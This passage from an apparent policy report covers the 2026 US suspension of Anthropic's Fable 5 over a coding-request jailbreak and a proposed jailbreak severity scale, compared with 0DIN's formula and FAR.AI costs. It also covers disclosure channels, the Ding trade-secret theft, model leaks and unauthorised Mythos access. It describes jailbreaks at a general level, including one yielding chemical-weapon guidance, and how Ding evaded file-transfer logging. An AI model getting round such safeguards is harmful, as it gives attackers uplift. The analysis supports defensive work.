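### The repair and the return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. No published document contains this demand, so it may have been an opening position or a loose summary of a more careful demand. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a joint method for judging which future jailbreaks were dangerous.

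Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved its use by American organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 was less protected than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. Fable 5 could not return until it had a better classifier.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers that still get through might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase in its announcement.

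Even an accurate classifier mostly stops honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that the classifier catches 99% of attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block about 100 harmless ones and one dangerous one. A small rise in the share of harmless requests flagged can therefore annoy many programmers. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", and argued that bugs do not disappear when a model has more trouble finding them.

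When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could spot the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the attacker still gets much the same help. In that case, the classifier does little to reduce whatever danger the help posed, while programmers put up with extra false alarms. The classifier is more useful if it also stops variations on the technique that would have reached Mythos's unusual abilities, but Anthropic did not claim that it does.

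The government's own testers seem to have been less worried than the officials who issued the order. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had taken the model off the market because of the old safeguards.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

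Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He did not say what would count as a failure, and the letter provides for no hearing or appeal. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. The arrangement instead depends largely on Anthropic staying on good terms with the Commerce Department. It came in the same month as Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models.

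### Whether any developer could prevent every jailbreak

If officials did demand guardrails that nobody could bypass, no current developer could have complied. Anthropic suspected that no company could achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI, which did not, has found a way past every system it has tested. Many of the security experts whom Herrera and Nolan cite also knew of no technical fix.

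Better engineering can make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, but it can't remove the problem Amazon's researchers ran into, which is that repairing a program requires the same knowledge as finding its weak points. Moussouris concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She was wrong in the narrow sense that the new classifier blocks that particular technique almost every time, but she was right about the trade-off, because it does so partly by refusing more of the ordinary work that programmers need.

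A company could go further and block all requests on the subject. Anthropic came close to this in biology and chemistry, where it sent most requests to Opus 4.8. Doing the same for software would stop people from using Fable 5 for programming, one of the main reasons to buy it. Attackers would still try to disguise their requests as something else, so the only certain way to meet the demand is to withdraw the model.

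The government also could not check that a company had succeeded. If testers made 3,000 independent attempts and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1% at the 95% confidence level, which is enough for a patient attacker with many accounts. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of, and Amazon's researchers took two days to find one that thousands of hours of testing had missed.

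A government can reasonably ask for less than perfection. It could require that no known technique unlock abilities beyond those of freely available models, and that the developer repair serious failures within a fixed time. The public evidence so far suggests that Fable 5 would have met the first requirement in June. The commitments in Lutnick's letter are closer to this standard than to perfection, since Anthropic has to detect and address risks, not eliminate them. But they do not specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may act. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to answer that question.

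## The proposed scale for rating jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor while officials treated it as a threat to national security, and they had no common measure of severity to settle the disagreement. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it complained that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. A few days later, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

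The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software companies know they will never remove every flaw, so they rank the ones they find. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's July newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

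### The four axes

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools already do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
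| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

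Capability gain, which earlier sections called uplift, is scored from 0 to 4. Unreliable output lowers the score because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. For example, if a jailbroken model reports fifty flaws and only three are real, an expert has to pick out the three.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills, the first being hacking and the second handling language models. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker a great deal of help but take a very patient prompter to operate, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

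### From scores to a level

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, or "informational", without further scoring. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the draft's examples of the two extremes: a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks (CJS-4), and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a database attack that beginners' tutorials explain (CJS-0).

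The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick fix; or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the draft sets no severity level at which a government should suspend a model, so officials and a company could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to suspend the model.

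### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is free software built into many other programs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. It was serious enough that the US government's new Cyber Safety Review Board devoted its first review to the flaw's disclosure in December 2021.

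Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it. No other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain would have been large. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, but the assessor could raise the final level because the flaw was so dangerous.

Now suppose that someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell in an old program. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing in both cases. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS rates the flaw itself rather than what the jailbreak adds.

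### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same flaws that Fable 5 found when given Amazon's "fix this code" request, and could write the same demonstration exploit. If that is correct, the capability gain is zero, and the finding that led to Fable 5's removal from the market rates CJS-0.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important model in that comparison because its weights are open. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have their own safeguards, so an attacker might need to jailbreak them too.

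If the other models had failed, the assessor would have had to score all four axes. The scores below are illustrative, and the range of 0 to 4 for each axis is an assumption.

| Axis | If other models could do the same | If they could not | Reason for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so scoring stops | 2 | New help, but mostly with minor flaws |
| Breadth | – | 2 | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
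| Ease of weaponization | – | 2 | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | – | 0 or 4 | Amazon reported it privately, but any programmer might type the request |
| Total out of 16 | CJS-0 | 6 or 10 | |

The scale would therefore have narrowed the June dispute to whether a freely available model could do this as well, which testers could have answered in a day or two. That would have been an improvement on a 90-minute deadline and a telephone call. The scale would have helped less with discoverability, where the draft supports both the lowest score and the highest. Press reports of the technique would have made that score a 4, so public argument about a jailbreak can raise its official severity rating.

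The scale would not have addressed the administration's better argument, that a later jailbreak might reach the abilities that set Mythos apart, because CJS rates jailbreaks that people have already found. The Center for a New American Security (2026), an American think tank, points to a finding in Anthropic's own launch documents that is more worrying than Amazon's. AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to longer tasks with AI agents within days. An official deciding whether to act in June had more reason to ask for a rating of that technique than of Amazon's.

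AISI's work also shows that adding up the scores can rank a less serious jailbreak above a more serious one. On the same illustrative scale, a secret technique that unlocked all of a model's hacking abilities with one prompt would get 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. A public technique that worked just as broadly and easily but gave attackers only slight help would get 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The assessor could correct this by raising the level of the secret technique.

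Low discoverability also gives little protection against a state. A technique that takes specialists months to find is out of reach for most criminals, but an intelligence service can pay specialists for that long and has no reason to tell anyone when they succeed. Discoverability probably deserves less weight than the other three axes for the threats that most concern governments.

### A scale that counts vendors

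The bug bounty company 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, already had a scale of its own. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework* (JEF) gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and BM is the share of tested models it breaks. 0DIN caps these counts at 5 vendors and 31 models. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and is zero if the technique can't be moved from one subject to another. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique breaks 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. Its score is 6.95.

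The two scales can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose 0DIN's formula is applied to five kinds of hacking task. Jailbreak A is a well-known prompt that works on nearly everything but yields only what a free model would provide anyway. Jailbreak B works on only one task and one model, but it lets that model find flaws that no other model can find.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
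| Vendors broken | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Models broken | 25 of 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Subjects | 5 of 5 | Not retargetable, so 0 |
| Quality of answers | 80% | 100% |
| JEF score | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| CJS capability gain | 0 | Up to 4 |
| CJS result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 |

The two scales treat other companies' models in opposite ways. If a technique gets the same answer from every model on the market, 0DIN gives it a higher score because more products need repair, while Anthropic would give it a lower one because no single model adds much. 0DIN's method makes sense for a business deciding what to pay a researcher, or for a customer who uses several vendors. CJS is closer to what a government needs, because it measures what an attacker gains from one more broken model.

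0DIN announced in June that it already had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bug bounty had produced only two, each limited to a particular task. Both counts may be right, but without a scale like the proposed one, an official can't tell from either whether any of the techniques would help someone break into a ministry's computer systems.

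### A moving baseline

Capability gain is scored relative to existing tools, so a score can fall as those tools improve. Log4Shell's score fell to zero mainly because scanners could detect it and companies could repair their software. But a jailbreak's score also falls when attackers get better tools elsewhere, even though that makes nobody safer.

AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, so a jailbreak that gave attackers the full abilities of a new closed model might be rated critical in January and informational by August, even if the developer never repaired it. Attackers would still have those abilities in August, and so would many more people. If every model improved at the same pace, the gap between the best jailbroken model and the best free one would stay the same, and so would the scores, even though both models would become far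 more dangerous.

A good reply to this, for anyone deciding whether to block a particular request, is that blocking Fable 5 from doing something Kimi does for free barely inconveniences attackers but does inconvenience defenders. Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, points out that an advanced ability today may be ordinary defensive practice later. The top level of a fixed scale would gradually fill with things that every security team does.

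Anthropic has already loosened its own rules on searching code for flaws. In June, a method of bypassing Fable 5's limits on such searches led to the suspension. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, states that the new model lets every customer search source code for flaws.

The reply is weaker as a guide for governments, which also need to know how dangerous the generally available tools are. CJS does not measure this, and a minister could easily mistake a low score for a sign of safety. One remedy would be to publish two scores, one measured against today's tools and one against the tools of a fixed date, such as January 2026. If a jailbreak scored 0 on the first and 4 on the second, readers could see that the danger remained but had spread to other tools.

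One company's weak safeguards can also shift the baseline for others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. It reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests. If a model that anyone can break for $300 counts as an existing tool, its maker's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at every other company, giving each slightly less reason to fix its own. 0DIN avoids a similar problem by rejecting techniques that work only on Grok, Mistral or Command R, whose models it considers too willing to break their own rules. The CJS draft would benefit from a comparable rule, perhaps one that counted a model as an existing tool only if an attacker could use it without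 a jailbreak.

### Companies as their own examiners

The rule against lowering a level does little to stop companies from playing down their own failures, because the company also calculates the initial level. A company that wanted a low rating would only need to score capability gain at zero, which ends the process. In Amazon's case, Anthropic chose the rival models, ran the comparison and reported the result.

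Anthropic has begun to describe its own products in the scale's terms. In its September system card, the company wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That statement would still be true if testers had found several high-severity jailbreaks, one level below critical.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to understate how severe jailbreaks are, because they like to advertise that their models withstand attack. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They still support the CJS scale and want other companies to adopt it, because one developer might give its top rating to a flaw that another considers minor.

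Outsiders could check the most important score fairly easily by running the prompts on Kimi and reading the responses. But the prompts are too dangerous to publish, so a body that can keep them secret, such as AISI or CAISI, would have to do the check.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber would move the scale to an independent organisation and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The newsletter's writer acknowledges that he is also a founding member. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would go further by having government agencies define the hazard levels and independent examiners check each company's safeguards.

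So far, an industry body has taken up the work instead. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes. A forum makes it harder for one company to skew the scale in its favour, but its members still share an interest in low scores.

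Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to repair by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The CJS draft also has no axis for what the affected system does, even though the same technique could make a shop's chatbot rude and make an agent with access to a power company's controls extremely dangerous.

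### Biology

CJS covers only cyberattacks for now, so it leaves out chemical and biological weapons, the subject on which a government might most want a warning. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind. Safeguards keep customers from getting that help, but no shared scale exists for rating jailbreaks that bypass these safeguards.

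The four axes would have to be adapted for biology. Anthropic gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts, which makes sense in hacking, where experts do the most damage. In biology much of the worry is about novices, so help that an expert would find trivial might deserve a high score. Help is also much harder to measure in biology. A tester can check in an afternoon whether Kimi can find the same software flaw, but Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial with novices still gave an uncertain result.

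0DIN tests dangerous chemistry and biology, but its scores don't measure uplift either. Its five standard subjects are methamphetamine, fentanyl, a nerve agent, anthrax and the opening chapter of *Harry Potter*, which tests whether a model will copy protected text. Each subject adds 0.6 points for retargetability, so a technique earns as many of these points for reproducing *Harry Potter* as for describing a biological weapon. FAR.AI's leaderboard covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and its measure in dollars is easy to understand. It shows how hard a model is to break, which a buyer or regulator would want to know, but not how much an attacker gains from breaking it.

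### Where to report a jailbreak

No scale can rate a jailbreak that the finder keeps, sells or posts on social media. The choice of channel even affects the CJS score, because a technique that a trusted researcher reports in confidence gets 0 for discoverability and a published one gets full marks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the routes open to outside researchers in August 2026:

| Developer and subject | Route | Conditions |
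|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open programme on the reporting site HackerOne | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; the finder may publish after agreeing the timing and may warn other companies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty programmes | Accepted applicants only; a confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No place to describe the technique and no promise of action |
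| SpaceXAI | An email address | No commitment to respond |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Its security programme excludes them |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address, when the company was still called xAI. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in under three weeks, which supports their view.

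The confidentiality agreements serve a sensible purpose by stopping whoever finds a technique from publishing it before the developer has blocked it. But under Anthropic's agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers need the company's consent to disclose even those it has already fixed. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a government, or another company whose models have the same weakness. This is a particular problem for CJS, because working out capability gain requires trying the technique on other companies' models.

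Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality to end after a repair or a fixed period, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, warn every affected company at once and publish statistics on repair times. The CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process.

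A clearinghouse would rate jailbreaks in place of the model's developer, which has the most to lose from the rating. It would also hold working jailbreaks for all the leading models, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The CERT centre has long run a similar risk with unrepaired software flaws, but a stolen universal jailbreak could unlock a whole class of tasks at once. A clearinghouse would therefore need much better security than a typical research non-profit has.

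## Thefts and leaks of models and AI secrets so far

There is no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Even *America's Endangered AI*, which argues for protecting weights, takes its precedents from the telecommunications and wind turbine industries. In the AI theft that American courts have examined most closely, Google engineer Linwei Ding took plans for the computers that train models, not the models themselves.

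### How Ding took Google's files

Ding joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in the company's data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), between May 2022 and May 2023 he pasted text from these documents into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. Google logged transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

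Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to the Courthouse News article *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered the design of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded a second company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. One Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

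On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files while in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they began. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

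Google already had the necessary logs but didn't search them fully until it learned of the conference. If Ding had not attended the conference or uploaded anything in December, he might well have reached Beijing before anyone checked the logs.

### A theft but not espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for stealing trade secrets. It requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

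A jury convicted a former Google engineer on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

On 20 August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted of espionage, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of that charge and left the theft convictions in place. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. They argued that he could have had the plan from the beginning, and that downloading the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same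 crime. Chhabria did not think they had presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it any secrets.

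On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a small fine. The Justice Department is appealing against his acquittal for espionage, and Ding is appealing against his conviction for theft.

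The law distinguishes theft from espionage by the thief's intent, but a thief who only wants money can still give a state something strategically valuable. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. China cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so such designs could also help it get round American export controls.

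In an application to a Shanghai talent programme, Ding promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. A promise in a funding application is weak evidence of what he could have delivered. To convict him, prosecutors had to prove theft and intent, but not that anyone had built a supercomputer from the files, so the trial did not establish what China gained.

The US government then punished the companies without a criminal trial. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the start-up programme that had funded it) and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. The finding is compatible with Chhabria's ruling because it does not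 accuse the Chinese state. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

### Weights that leaked

Complete weights have leaked, but from models that their makers had already shared with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then the model had spread too widely to recall.

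LLaMA was weaker than the best closed models of its time. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak gave outsiders a head start of less than five months. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed.

In both cases, someone passed on a file that the company had already shared with outsiders, so neither leak is much evidence of how well a company could protect a closed model's weights from an intruder.

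### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to a far more capable model, though there is no evidence that they copied it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg's sources were one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

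*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined this person's access with a guess about where Anthropic had put the model. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

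Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. If that is right, the group could use Mythos but did not have a copy of the model.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Lindner added that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing, and nobody has published evidence that China did. But the forum's success makes it more likely that a competent intelligence service could have done the same, since such a service could deliberately recruit a contractor's employee.

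### Know-how as a target

The Mythos group benefited from an earlier theft of information that would have seemed minor on its own. Other know-how is valuable in itself, such as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect it. Ding's files were mostly about chips and data centres, but protecting them posed much the same problem, because many engineers needed them for their work.

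The study's main evidence for the value of such insights is a measure of progress. For language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If a model needs computing power C₀ with today's methods, then the same performance *t* months later needs

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

At that rate, the computing power required falls to about 35% of the original after one year and to an eighth after two. A developer whose methods were two years behind would need eight times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model.

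Stolen methods could help a country that is short of chips train its next models with the chips it already has. Stolen weights give it only one finished model, which open-weight models may match within months.

But the eight-month figure probably overstates what a spy could steal. It covers all improvements in method, and researchers published many of the most important ones. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Only the methods that companies keep secret are worth stealing, and a rival's own researchers may discover some of those anyway. The leading companies now publish less about how they train their models, so the secret share has probably grown since 2023, but outsiders can't easily measure it.

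Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining insights. The experts they consulted considered human spying and careless staff highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states.

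The study defines five *insight security levels* (ISLs), which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic security that hardly affects daily work |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, and the first limits on who sees what |
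| ISL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Formal classification of information, a programme to detect disloyal staff, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 | Ordinary operations of leading intelligence services | Isolated, shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | The strictest separation of people, information and systems, possibly with government help |

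The main principle from ISL2 upwards is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. The levels supplement rather than replace the protection of weights, partly because someone who has a model's weights can learn some of its methods from them. A company that thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights may still choose a higher level for them, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level for any particular company.

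Google already had several ISL3-type controls when Ding was copying files. According to the indictment, it restricted access to sensitive documents, logged file transfers, automatically checked for suspicious logins and limited network access from China. Stricter compartmentalisation might have reduced the loss, since Ding wrote software for graphics chips and may not have needed detailed specifications of a different chip. But engineers who can't read about neighbouring parts of a system make more mistakes and work more slowly.

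Even under ISL5, an engineer who left would still remember what he had learned. Google and the FBI could trace Ding because he copied files. If he had joined Rongshu with only his memory, he would have taken less detail, but prosecutors would have had far less evidence. Vetting and travel limits are meant to reduce that risk, but they would most affect the foreign researchers whom Hendrycks and colleagues did not want to drive away. This drawback is greater when protecting insights than when protecting weights, because a company can keep most of its staff away from the weights but has to tell its researchers how its models work.

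### Why so few thefts are public

The short list of known cases could mean that thefts are rare, that victims don't notice them, or that victims keep quiet.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data centres | An indictment, nearly two years after the first upload |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details from an internal staff forum | A newspaper, more than a year later |
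| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | The leaker posted them |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | The leaked copy appeared online |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | A news agency, within weeks |

The OpenAI case is the best evidence that companies sometimes keep breaches secret. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a company cannot easily rule out a foreign intelligence service by itself.

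Some thefts probably go unnoticed. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google, a large company with experienced security staff, took 19 months to discover it. A professional intelligence service would presumably make fewer mistakes and would not have its agent pitch the results at an investor conference, as Ding did. The known cases involve people who were careless or wanted attention. This may be because more careful thieves have not been caught, or because nobody else has tried.

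The absence of a public case of weight theft is fairly good evidence against dozens of thefts but very weak evidence against one or two. Suppose companies detect 30% of weight thefts and half of those become public, so that each theft has a 15% chance of becoming known. Three independent thefts would then all stay hidden about 61% of the time, ten about 20% and twenty about 4%. The detection and disclosure rates are invented, but similar rates would support the same conclusion.

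American agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. This suggests that the companies do not have the weights of the leading American models, because if they did, they would have little need to distil them. Chinese intelligence could still have the weights. It might well keep a copied model from the companies, because every additional user would make discovery more likely.

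## Copying American models through their answers

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their AI models on the answers of American ones. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said in a joint advisory that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that this practice, known as distillation, was the core of their development strategy.

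The evidence is fairly good that several of these companies used false accounts to collect answers in bulk, but much weaker that they depend on those answers. Some of the dates in the advisory cannot be right.

### The accusations

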